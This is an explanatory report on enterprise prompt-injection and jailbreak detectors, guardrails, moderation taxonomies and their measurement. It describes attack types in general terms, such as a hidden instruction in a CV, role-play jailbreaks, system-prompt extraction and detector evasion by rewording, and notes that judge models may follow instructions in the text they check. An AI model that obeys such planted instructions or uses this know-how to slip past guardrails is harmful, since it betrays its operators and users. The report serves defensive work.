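# Prompt-Injection and Jailbreak Detection Products in Enterprise AI: How They Work, What They Catch, and How They Combine with Content Moderation and Data-Leak Prevention

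## What are these products, and what are they meant to stop?

Prompt-injection and jailbreak detection products are security software that companies place around an AI model, usually a large language model, which writes by predicting how a text continues. They scan text going into and out of the model for attempts to manipulate it, harmful content and confidential data. A check like this, which runs outside the model, is called a guardrail, and it can allow, block, alter or log the text. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) describes the tools as "bolt-on applications". They leave the model itself unchanged.

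In *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market*, Zeltser (2026) counts more than a hundred products that cover the data moving through running AI systems, the largest group in a catalogue of AI security products. Zeltser compares them to two older kinds of software: web application firewalls, which filter the traffic reaching a website, and data-leak prevention (DLP), which looks for confidential material leaving a company.

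### How an application builds a prompt

A company that deploys an AI application, the operator, rarely sends the model only the user's question. The application puts the question into a longer text, the prompt. The US standards institute NIST (2025) gives the example of a financial assistant. The operator has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before everything else and tells the model to be a helpful financial assistant and to be concise. A user asks for a company's net income in a certain quarter, gets an answer, and then asks about its cash flow. The application searches a database for relevant documents, such as the company's earnings announcement, and combines them with the system prompt and the conversation so far to form the new prompt. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation. The model then answers.

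The parts of a prompt come from sources with very different authority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sorts them into five levels. From highest to lowest, these are the model provider's rules, the application developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's messages, and outside content (retrieved documents and the results of software tools). The model should use outside content as information but not follow instructions in it.

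The model, however, receives all five levels as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent that with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the form's content as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because nothing inside it marks one token as an instruction and another as data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure, and advises buyers to beware of any product whose vendor promises to "stop" it.

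Researchers are trying to build the missing boundary between instructions and data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) changes how a model represents its input. Each token enters a model as a list of numbers, and *ASIDE* applies a fixed rotation to those numbers for every token of data, so the same word is represented differently in a document and in an instruction. Models trained this way separated instructions from data much better and held up better in prompt-injection tests, with no loss of performance. However, the method does not provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does. It also requires changing and training the model, which a company that only rents access to one cannot do.

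The more common approach is to leave the model's design alone and train it to respect the ranking of sources. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how well this works, using 2,688 test scenarios and 32 model configurations. All three authors work for HiddenLayer, a security vendor with an interest in the result. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so the choice of model evidently matters a great deal. On average, models followed the higher-ranking instruction 84.6% of the time when a user's message contradicted the operator's instructions, but only 69.6% of the time when content returned by a tool contradicted the user. Even the best configuration sometimes failed, although the scenarios were prepared in advance and did not include an attacker who changes approach after each failure.

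### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. In a direct prompt injection, the user types that text. For example, a garden shop's online assistant may be allowed to quote only list prices, but a customer could word a message so that it promises half off a lawnmower, at the shop's expense. A customer might also try to get the system prompt, or records that the assistant can look up but should not disclose.

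An indirect prompt injection arrives in a document, email, web page or tool result. David C gives the example of a system that scores job applicants' CVs for a recruiter. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the model follows that instruction, even though the applicant never had access to the recruiter's software. NIST points out that the attacker is a third party and the person harmed is often the user. Such an attack can falsify the result, as in the CV case, expose private data, or make the assistant useless. Suspending the user's account is a reasonable response to direct injection, but here it would punish a recruiter who has done nothing wrong. A product that scans only what the recruiter types will also miss the hidden line.

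A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user tries to get a model to produce something its developer or operator has forbidden. A harmless example is a pupil who persuades a homework helper to write a gory ghost story, against the school's rules. In serious cases, the user seeks something like instructions for building a weapon. The harm then falls on third parties, and the operator is exposed to legal claims and embarrassment.

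Experts distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections in different ways. Palit and Woods separate them by goal. A jailbreak aims to break the model's safety rules, while a prompt injection aims to extract data or corrupt what the application does. NIST holds that a user can do both in one message, since a jailbreak may work by overriding the system prompt. The pupil's message would count as both. The label often makes little difference to whether a product should let the message through, but it matters a lot when a tester reports a score for "jailbreaks" or "injections" without explaining which texts were in the test.

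It is also unclear how much damage prompt injection does in practice. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a ranking of the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the August 2026 edition ranked prompt injection first, as both earlier editions had, although it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the incident count cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if few people attempted the attack.

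### Guardrails and alignment

Current chatbots usually refuse to help with a crime even without a guardrail, because of alignment, which means training the model itself to behave as its developer wants. Developers mainly do this by having people rate the model's answers and training it towards the highly rated ones. They also collect jailbreaks that worked and train the model to refuse them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than a hundred experts, calls this a cat-and-mouse game, because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures. One initiative gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from volunteers and other members of the public.

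A guardrail leaves the model's training unchanged. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes the usual layout, in which one filter checks the user's prompt before it reaches the model and another checks the model's answer before it reaches the user. Each filter is often a guard model, which is a language model trained specifically to judge the safety of other models' inputs and outputs, and each adds computation. If a filter flags the prompt or the answer, the application typically replaces the answer with a polite refusal. Red Hat, a software company that sells AI products, also includes runtime guardrails, which check a model's tool calls before the tool runs.

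For many companies, an external filter is the only defence available. They use a model through another company's service and cannot inspect or retrain it, but still want to enforce rules its developer never thought of, such as a ban on discussing a pending merger. However, the filter can check only text. *Safety Beyond the Interface* argues for monitoring the model's internal state instead, because an injection has already taken effect inside the model by the time a filter examines the answer. This problem matters less for a chatbot, since a blocked answer does little harm, than for a model that has already used a tool.

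*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, states that a jailbreak succeeds against a guarded model only if the guardrail allows the text and the model still produces the harmful answer. If a guardrail misses one jailbreak in ten and the model answers one in ten, then one in a hundred would succeed, provided the two fail independently. NIST warns that they may not, because a detection system can fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. In the worst case, both would fail on the same jailbreaks, and one in ten would succeed, as many as without the guardrail.

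### What the checks look for, and where companies use them

Most of these products combine three functions. Attack detection searches for prompt injections and jailbreaks, using a component called the detector. Content moderation checks whether a text or image falls into a forbidden category such as hate, violence or self-harm. Data-leak prevention finds confidential or personal data in a text and blocks, masks or logs it.

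A text can fail any one of these checks and pass the other two. The hidden line in the CV contains nothing hateful or secret. An abusive message to a customer-service assistant may not be trying to manipulate it, and a spreadsheet of salaries is neither an attack nor offensive. Content moderation also covers cases that a model's own training tends to leave out. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) observes that most alignment work tests whether a model refuses a harmful request, and rarely whether it stops a harmless task when the material is harmful, such as translating a racist pamphlet.

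Which function matters most depends on where a company uses AI. When employees use outside AI services, data-leak prevention matters most, because the usual danger involves no attacker. An employee pastes a customer list or a password into a chatbot and so sends it to the company that runs the chatbot. OWASP ranks the disclosure of sensitive information second among its risks, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that experts' concern about it closely matches the record of incidents, unlike with prompt injection.

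With a customer-facing assistant, by contrast, the company runs the system and the user may be anyone. Palit and Woods describe chatbots of this kind that draw on internal databases, where a malicious question can extract company data or produce an answer that harms someone else and leaves the owner liable. All three functions apply to both questions and answers.

In an agent, the model can act as well as write. It chooses a tool, the application runs it, the result goes back into the prompt, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. Every round can bring in text that a stranger wrote. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists assistants with access to email, files, calendars and business systems among the uses most exposed to injection, because a successful attack can lead to unauthorised actions as well as leaked data. Some actions, such as sending an email to the wrong person,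 can't be undone. OWASP moved "excessive agency", its term for systems with more functions, permissions or independence than they need, from sixth place to third in 2026. In announcing the new list, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) urged companies to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to limit what it can reach.

### How to measure a detector

Every figure about these products is based on counting right and wrong decisions. Suppose a tester gives a detector 1,000 texts, 100 of them attacks and 900 harmless, with the following invented result.

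| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless texts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All texts | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detection rate (or recall) is the share of real attacks that the detector flags (90 of 100, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are attacks (90 of 135, or about 67%). One alarm in three is false, even though the detector wrongly flags only one harmless text in twenty, because harmless texts outnumber attacks nine to one. Precision falls as attacks become rarer, even if the other two rates stay the same. The same measures apply to content moderation and data-leak prevention, with violations in place of attacks.

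Many detectors give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the detector flag fewer texts. In the example, it might then flag 70 attacks and 9 harmless texts, which cuts the false-positive rate to 1% and raises precision to about 89%, but misses 20 more attacks. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, because a detector could catch every attack by flagging every text.

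Wang and colleagues also distinguish the pass guardrail rate from the attack success rate. The pass guardrail rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through, which is 10% in the table. The attack success rate is the share that ends in a harmful answer from the whole system. If the model refuses six of every ten attacks that reach it, the attack success rate is 4%. This rate depends on the model as well as the product, so it compares two products fairly only if the testers ran both in front of the same model.

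## How does a detector decide that a text is an attack?

Detectors differ mainly in how much computation they use on each text. The fastest ones look for known phrases and finish in under a millisecond, while the slowest use a large language model to classify the text, which takes a second or more. The delay matters because an application may need to check every message, retrieved document and tool result. If an agent makes twenty tool calls and each result needs a 1.5-second check, the task takes 30 seconds longer.

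### Rules and signatures

The simplest detector is a list of patterns. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of injection detectors, describes one with four groups of patterns: phrases that cancel earlier instructions, requests for the system prompt, wording that gives the model a new role, and signs of encoded text. The detector flags a text if any pattern matches. It returns only yes or no, so it has no threshold to adjust, and an operator who gets too many false alarms has to edit the list. A signature is a narrower rule that matches one known attack, much as antivirus software recognises a known virus.

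Rules need no training, run on an ordinary processor, and let the operator see exactly which pattern caused an alarm. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026), which studies how to choose a detector for each text, reports that rules take less than a millisecond. They suit attacks that many people copy word for word. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), rules have high precision on the attack vocabulary they list but miss the same attack when it is reworded.

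Some early filters instead measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model, and flagged any text that was too improbable. Wang and colleagues note that this works only against attacks that contain unreadable strings of characters. An attack in plain English is as probable as any other English text.

### Similarity to known attacks

A detector can often recognise a reworded attack by comparing meanings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The operator stores the vectors of known attacks. When a new text arrives, the detector computes its vector *a* and compares it with each stored vector *b* by cosine similarity:

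cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers and the stored attack's vector is (3, 4). A new text with the vector (4, 3) has a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Another text, with the vector (5, 0), has a similarity of 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, the detector flags the first text and passes the second.

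This method suits variants of known attacks. An operator can add a newly discovered attack to the store in seconds, without retraining. However, a new kind of attack may resemble nothing in the store, and a harmless text, such as a teacher's question about how a famous jailbreak worked, may closely resemble an attack. Developers can reduce these false alarms by training a simple classifier on the vectors of both attacks and harmless texts. *Send a SCOUT First* gives a delay of about 10 milliseconds for classifiers of this kind.

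### Small classifiers

A fine-tuned classifier is a small language model that developers have trained further on texts labelled as attacks or harmless. Many build on DeBERTa, a family of open models from Microsoft that read text but do not write it. One prominent example, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, comes in two sizes. According to the documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the larger model has 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and takes 92 milliseconds to process a full-length text on a data-centre chip. The smaller model has 22 million parameters and takes 19 milliseconds. Meta's *Prompt Guard* page recommends the smaller model for English text where computing resources are limited, and tells users of the first Prompt Guard to move to Prompt Guard 2.

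Both models label a text benign or malicious. Meta counts a text as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or the attack would work. The first version had a separate label for text that a model might follow unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. Prompt Guard 2 therefore suits explicit attempts to take control of a model, and harmful requests that don't try to override earlier instructions are outside its scope.

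The models read at most 512 tokens at a time, roughly a page of text. Meta advises splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. Parallel scanning saves time, but each additional segment adds another chance of a false alarm. A 10,000-token contract has about twenty segments. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless contracts of that length (1 − 0.99²⁰).

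In 2023 the company Laiyer.ai fine-tuned a similar DeBERTa model with 184 million parameters, which the security vendor Protect AI now distributes. When Protect AI released a second version in 2024, it announced that its next models would go only to commercial partners, through its product Layer. Researchers still use both versions for comparison. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller classifier, with 47 million parameters, that takes about 50 milliseconds to run on an ordinary processor.

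### One message through a classifier

Suppose a customer writes to the garden shop's assistant, "Forget the blue one, please send me the green lawnmower." This is an ordinary order, but it starts a little like an attempt to cancel the assistant's instructions. The scores below are invented, but the steps are the ones a DeBERTa classifier follows.

The classifier first splits the message into about a dozen tokens, such as "Forget", "the" and "blue", and adds a marker at the beginning. It converts each token, including the marker, into a vector. The vectors pass through a series of layers, and each layer adjusts every vector based on the others. The vector for "Forget" changes because "the blue one" follows it. By the last layer, the marker's vector reflects the whole message.

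The model multiplies this vector by weights it learned in training and gets two scores, called logits. Here they are 0.4 for benign and 1.2 for malicious. A formula called softmax turns them into two positive numbers that add up to 1:

P(malicious) = e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.4) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49) ≈ 0.69

The message scores 0.69 for malicious and 0.31 for benign. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags it and the customer gets a refusal. Now suppose the same detector gives the hidden line in the job applicant's CV a score of 0.85. The threshold decides what happens to both:

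| Threshold | Lawnmower order (0.69) | Hidden line in CV (0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Flagged | Flagged |
| 0.65 | Flagged | Flagged |
| 0.8 | Passed | Flagged |
| 0.9 | Passed | Passed |

Only the 0.8 threshold classifies both texts correctly, and the operator would not know that without testing. With other texts, there may be no threshold that separates all attacks from all harmless messages.

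Developers therefore set thresholds by experiment. Neves and colleagues chose 0.65 because it gave the best balance on their validation data. Another method is to run the detector on harmless texts only and set the threshold so that a fixed share, such as 1%, score above it. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues argue in *PromptShield* (2025) for a much stricter limit on false alarms, because harmless texts greatly outnumber attacks. At one false alarm per thousand harmless texts, their detector caught 65% of the attacks in their test, and Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 9%.

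A tester can also make a detector look better by choosing a separate threshold for each test set. A company cannot do this with live traffic because it does not know which kind of text will come next. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own detector, avoids the problem by using one threshold for all sixteen test sets.

### Guard models

Guard models are larger, often with several billion parameters, and most can generate text. They read a user's request or a model's answer, usually along with a list of forbidden content, and write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Some also give the category of harm. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) presents a guard model that writes a single token. It compares the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" and chooses the label with the larger one, which is equivalent to applying softmax to the two logits and using a threshold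 of 0.5.

Oblakov and colleagues timed fifteen guard models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and found median delays of 14 to 243 milliseconds. Size explained only part of the difference. Their own model took 14 milliseconds in one software configuration and 33 in another. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, took 63 milliseconds in their test, but *Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) reports 387 milliseconds for it on a single desktop graphics card. A buyer can therefore compare delays only within the same test.

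Guard models suit jailbreaks and openly harmful requests, where the detector has to identify what the user wants. They are less suited to prompt injection, because an injected instruction may be harmless in itself. Addagada developed a DeBERTa classifier and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a 2024 model that Meta has since followed with Llama Guard 4. The classifier did better on all seven tests of injections and disguised attacks, although Llama Guard 3 is more than forty times larger. Llama Guard 3 did better on five of six tests of harmful content.

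### General-purpose models as judges

The most expensive method is to ask a general-purpose model, such as Gemini or GPT, whether a text is an attack. The operator writes the model's prompt and can change it in minutes, without any training. The model can also read the whole conversation and explain its verdict.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, runs a judge of this kind in front of public-service chatbots. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes its design. The model is prompted to look past a request's framing, classify what the user actually wants, draft a verdict and criticise the draft. It then gives a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence. The software converts the six possible results into scores from 0.0 (safe, high confidence) to 1.0 (attack, high confidence), so the operator can still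 set a threshold.

Le and colleagues tested several detectors on 770 harmless messages from real government chatbots and 159 AI-generated attacks. A judge using Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite model caught 87% of the attacks with 82% precision and took about 1.5 seconds. Meta's Prompt Guard took 0.04 seconds and caught 16%. The gap is partly due to the choice of attacks. Many were disguised harmful requests, which Meta did not train Prompt Guard to flag because they need not override any instruction. The test set is also small, and Le and colleagues designed the winning judge themselves.

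An operator with access to the judge's logits can get a finer score. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a model grade how malicious a text is from 0 to 9 and applies softmax to the logits of the ten digits. Suppose the digits 2, 3 and 4 get probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The grade is then 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.2, whereas a written answer would have been 3. The model also grades how benign the text is, using a second prompt. If that grade is 7.0, it counts as 9 − 7.0 = 2.0 on the malicious scale. The final score is the average of 3.2 and 2.0, or 2.6, which the detector compares with its threshold.

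Judges suit jailbreaks that depend on context or subtle wording. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 specialised and general-purpose systems. The general-purpose models had the higher median detection rate on three of the four jailbreak test sets, but the closed frontier models cost ten to a hundred times as much as specialised detectors. Two dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection.

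Le and colleagues found that a judge can give the same text different verdicts on different runs, even with the model's randomness set to zero. Because a judge is a language model that follows instructions, it may also follow instructions in the text it examines. Biswas (2026) points out in *Confidently Wrong* that attackers can exploit this weakness, which a simple classifier does not have.

### Canary strings

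Canary strings detect an attack by its result. The operator puts a random string, perhaps sixteen characters long, into the system prompt, and the application searches every answer for it, which takes well under a millisecond. The string has no other purpose, so if it appears in an answer, the model has almost certainly disclosed part of its instructions. The application can then withhold the answer, and the operator can add the user's message to the store of known attacks.

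A canary string detects only system prompt extraction, and only if the leaked text contains the string. It does not detect an answer that paraphrases the instructions.

### Whether a score is a probability

Softmax always produces numbers that look like probabilities, but they may not be accurate. A detector is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about one in five texts with a score near 0.2 is an attack. The designers of GovTech's judge, for example, assigned its scores as labels, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such texts are attacks.

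Biswas tested the calibration of three classifiers (Protect AI's second model and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2). For each, Biswas chose a threshold on a simple public set of direct injections, aiming for 1% false positives, and then kept it fixed for other kinds of text. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the classifier and the kind of attack. In every case, the missed attacks had an average score of 0.01 or less. The thresholds may partly explain this, since missed attacks always score below the threshold, so a low threshold allows only low scores. Even so, if a company's reviewers see only uncertain cases, meaning texts with middling scores, they would not see these attacks.

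The usual measure of calibration can hide the problem because it averages the gap between scores and real frequencies over all texts, both attacks and harmless ones. In a test of 778 harmless texts and 60 attacks that Biswas had placed in emails and tables, one of the Prompt Guard 2 models had an overall error of 0.06 but an error of 0.91 on the attacks alone. Attacks were about 7% of the texts, so they added only about 0.065 to the average. The overall error of such a detector falls further as attacks become rarer.

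### Where the training examples come from

Classifiers and guard models learn from labelled examples. Because real attacks on companies rarely become public, developers begin with public collections of injections and jailbreaks. Le and colleagues criticise these collections as repetitive and outdated, and find their harmless examples too easy, since many are greetings or simple factual questions. A detector can score well on such a collection by looking for a few keywords.

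Games are a second source of attacks. In Gandalf, made by the security vendor Lakera, players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password, and its defences grow stronger with each level. Gandalf and similar games such as Mosscap yield thousands of attacks by real people who adapted to a defence. However, the players wanted to solve a puzzle. Le and colleagues make this objection to two other games, HackAPrompt and Tensor Trust, and warn that a detector may learn the style of the game and still miss a realistic attempt to steal data.

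Developers also generate examples. Jacob and colleagues took ordinary application requests, such as a passage to summarise, and inserted unrelated instructions using published templates. Meta added synthetic injections and attacks that its own testers had used against earlier versions of Prompt Guard. Oblakov and colleagues paired many of their harmful examples with harmless ones on a related subject, such as drugs and pharmacology, so that the model could not treat the topic alone as a sign of harm.

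Synthetic training data can make a detector flag harmless text. An earlier version of Addagada's classifier, trained partly on synthetic attacks against agents, flagged 96.5% of harmless agent prompts. It had presumably learned to classify anything resembling an agent's prompt as an attack. Addagada retrained it from scratch without synthetic examples, and the current version flagged none of 208 harmless agent prompts.

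Outsiders often cannot check what data a detector was trained on. In *Details of training dataset(s)*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user timesler asked Protect AI which data it had used for its second model. The company answered that it had combined public datasets with custom injections, and that it balances transparency with confidentiality.

### How overlap with test data inflates scores

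The simplest kind of contamination occurs when the same text appears in both the training and test data. Oblakov and colleagues report that their model caught 99.9% of injections in a Russian-language test, but that at least 27.1% of the test set overlapped with its training data. Removing duplicates does not fully solve the problem, because texts from the same source also share a format and vocabulary.

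Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this second effect with 18 datasets containing 105,000 texts. Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, trained classifiers on a language model's internal state as it read each text. Their performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text; guessing gives 0.5. When the training and test texts came from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after training on the others, the AUC fell to 0.912. This means an attack scored lower than a harmless text in 8.8% of pairs, up from 0.4%.

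The explanation is that six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless texts. One of the harmless sets consists of emails from the energy company Enron. A classifier that recognises their format will classify them all correctly without learning anything about attacks.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen released detectors and found that a detector's ranking on one set of attacks did little to predict its ranking on another. At a false-positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with inserted instructions, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA. The BIPIA attacks in Liu's test were not among those examples, but they came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds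 of document.

Liu also tested whether a detector does better on attacks whose wording it saw in training. PIGuard was trained on 53 of 62 attacks from another collection, but as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside the results of software tools. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the texts with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the rest, so familiarity with the wording gave no advantage. The form of the surrounding text seems to matter more. The best detector on both of Liu's agent tests, from Horizon-Labs, was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool results. It caught 82.2% of attacks in AgentDojo and all of them in the other agent test, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the tests. On BIPIA it caught only 37.7%.

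The choice of test data can greatly affect a detector's measured performance, as results for the Laiyer.ai model and its Protect AI successor show. The *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* reports 99.99% accuracy for the first version on the developers' own evaluation set. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports 94.8% accuracy and a 99.6% detection rate for the second version on a later dataset. But in Liu's main AgentDojo test, with false positives held to 1%, each version caught fewer than one attack in a hundred.

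### Why a detector needs the application's instructions

Some texts are attacks in one application and ordinary requests in another. "Answer in German from now on" is an ordinary request when a user types it, but it is an injection if it arrives in a supplier's email and the user asked only for a summary in English. To distinguish the two cases, a detector needs information about where the sentence came from and what the operator and user wanted, as well as the sentence itself.

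Jacob and colleagues divide each request into the application's own prompt and the data the application adds to it, and they define an injection as data that subverts the prompt. A message typed into a plain chatbot has no application prompt to subvert, so they label all such messages harmless in their training data. Their detector is therefore not meant to catch jailbreaks in a chatbot.

Liu's results show that attacks are hard to detect when their wording is harmless. One group of BIPIA attacks consists of instructions to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector caught more than 39% of these attacks except PIGuard, which had been trained on similar examples.

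Giving a detector more context does not always help. Liu gave two general-purpose models the user's request along with each tool result and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. At 1% false positives, they caught between 54% and 78% of attacks in the agent tests, but at most 20% of the unrelated tasks in BIPIA. Liu tried only one prompt, which focused on actions, so a different one might have worked better. When Liu also gave the user's request to Sheltron, a classifier with 68 million parameters, its false-positive rate on tool results in one test rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's developers had not documented this use and may not have trained the model for it.

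A company can also train a classifier to recognize what is normal in its own application. Meta recommends training Prompt Guard further on the application's prompts, because many attacks make sense only in the application they target. A line such as "approve this candidate" could do harm in a recruiter's system but not in a garden shop's assistant.

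## How do the products judge whether content is harmful?

A moderation filter judges a text by its subject and the harm it could do, while an attack detector looks for manipulation, whatever the subject. Four messages to the garden shop's assistant show how the results combine if both checks work correctly:

| | Moderation filter flags it | Moderation filter passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack detector flags it | A customer invents a role in which the assistant has no rules, to get a joke that demeans an ethnic group | A customer tries to override the price list and buy a lawnmower at half price |
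| Attack detector passes it | A customer threatens to hurt the delivery driver | A customer asks how long the warranty lasts |

Vendors organise the checks for harmful content and prompt attacks differently. In Bedrock Guardrails, a product of Amazon's cloud division AWS, "prompt attack" is a sixth category beside five kinds of harm, according to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*. Switching on that category has no effect unless the application tags the part of the prompt that came from the user. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes one set of classifiers that grades harm at four levels and a separate, optional classifier that gives a yes-or-no result for jailbreaks.

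### Categories of harm

Each filter has a taxonomy, which lists and defines categories of harmful content. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has four: hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm. Bedrock Guardrails has five: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, and misconduct, which covers crime, fraud and taking advantage of people. Google's guard model ShieldGemma detects sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, according to *TRACE*, a comparison of such models by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026).

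These lists leave different gaps. A request for help with a fake insurance claim counts as misconduct in Bedrock but fits none of Azure's four categories, and Bedrock has no equivalent of Azure's self-harm category. A company that switches between the two products changes what it blocks, even if it tries to keep the same settings. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes preview features that let customers fill some gaps by defining or training new categories.

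### Severity and confidence

Microsoft's service grades text in each category from 0 to 7, based on how serious the consequences of showing it would be. It can also merge neighbouring levels into four: safe (0–1), low (2–3), medium (4–5) and high (6–7).

Microsoft's examples for self-harm show how the severity scale works. Telling a colleague not to "keep killing yourself over this project" gets 0, and a line about Oedipus stabbing his eyes gets 2. A message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice gets 3. A joke about people killing themselves gets 4. The default threshold for text models is medium, so the filter blocks the joke and lets the request for advice reach the model. Letting the request through is probably better, since a flat refusal could make things worse, but the severity score does not measure how urgently a person needs help.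 An operator who wants to send such users to a helpline can have the service annotate messages, which reports the category and severity without blocking anything.

Some of the definitions cover harmless material. Microsoft rates historical references to genocide as medium violence even if the writer does not endorse it, so the default setting could block part of a history lesson. But Microsoft also lists history among the safe contexts, so the lesson might be allowed. For images, Microsoft rates pictures of the "No Hate Speech" movement as low, because that level includes positive sentiment about identity groups. The default threshold for image models is also low, so a classifier that followed the definitions exactly would block an anti-racism poster.

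Bedrock's scale measures something else. As AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains, it grades how confident the classifier is that a text belongs to a category, regardless of how serious the text is. One of Microsoft's examples of low-severity hate is "I hate you! You are so stupid." Azure's default lets that through. Bedrock would presumably classify it as an insult with high confidence and block it even at the weakest filter strength. The settings also share names but have opposite effects:

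| Setting | Azure threshold blocks | Bedrock filter strength blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium and high severity | High confidence only |
| Medium | Medium and high severity | High and medium confidence |
| High | High severity only | High, medium and low confidence |

Microsoft labels the Low threshold "least restrictive" and the High threshold "most restrictive", which is the reverse of the behaviour it describes beside those labels. An operator who wants the strictest filter and follows the labels would choose High, which blocks the least.

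### Rules that the customer writes

No general taxonomy covers a rule such as a bank's ban on investment advice from its assistant, so Bedrock lets operators define denied topics. An operator can set up to 30, each with a name, a definition of up to 200 characters and, optionally, up to five sample phrases. The filter checks prompts and answers against every topic. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* tells customers not to write exceptions or negative definitions, such as everything "except medical information". The bank's definition of investment advice therefore should not add that the assistant may still explain what a bond is.

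Word lists are simpler and block only exact matches. AWS allows up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each and provides a ready-made list of profanities (*Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*). Word lists suit competitors' names, but they ignore meaning. If the garden shop bans the name of a rival called Evergreen, the filter could also block a question about evergreen hedges, and it would miss misspellings of the rival's name.

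The most flexible method is to give a model the customer's whole policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. The customer writes rules in ordinary language, and the application sends them to the model with the text to judge. The model reasons in writing about how the rules apply, then gives a verdict with an explanation. As with a general-purpose judge, the customer can change the rules without retraining the model.

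This flexibility slows each check. A model that writes 200 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second takes two seconds per check, whereas a guard model that writes a one-token verdict can finish in a few hundredths of a second. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu observe in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) that guard models that reason first do not consistently outperform those that answer directly.

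Islam and colleagues tried to make the reasoning more useful. Their guard model, ARBITER, writes the strongest case that a request is harmless and the strongest case that it is harmful, then compares the two and decides. This should help with ambiguous requests, where a model that settles on one reading too early will either refuse a harmless request or miss a harmful one. They also changed the training, which normally averages the model's error over all the tokens in the target output. With 300 tokens of reasoning and a one-token verdict, the verdict contributes only about 0.3% of that average (1/301). They instead average the error within each part separately and add the results using chosen weights, so the verdict counts for much more. ARBITER did better than other guard models on three moderation benchmarks, although it still has to write all its reasoning for every request.

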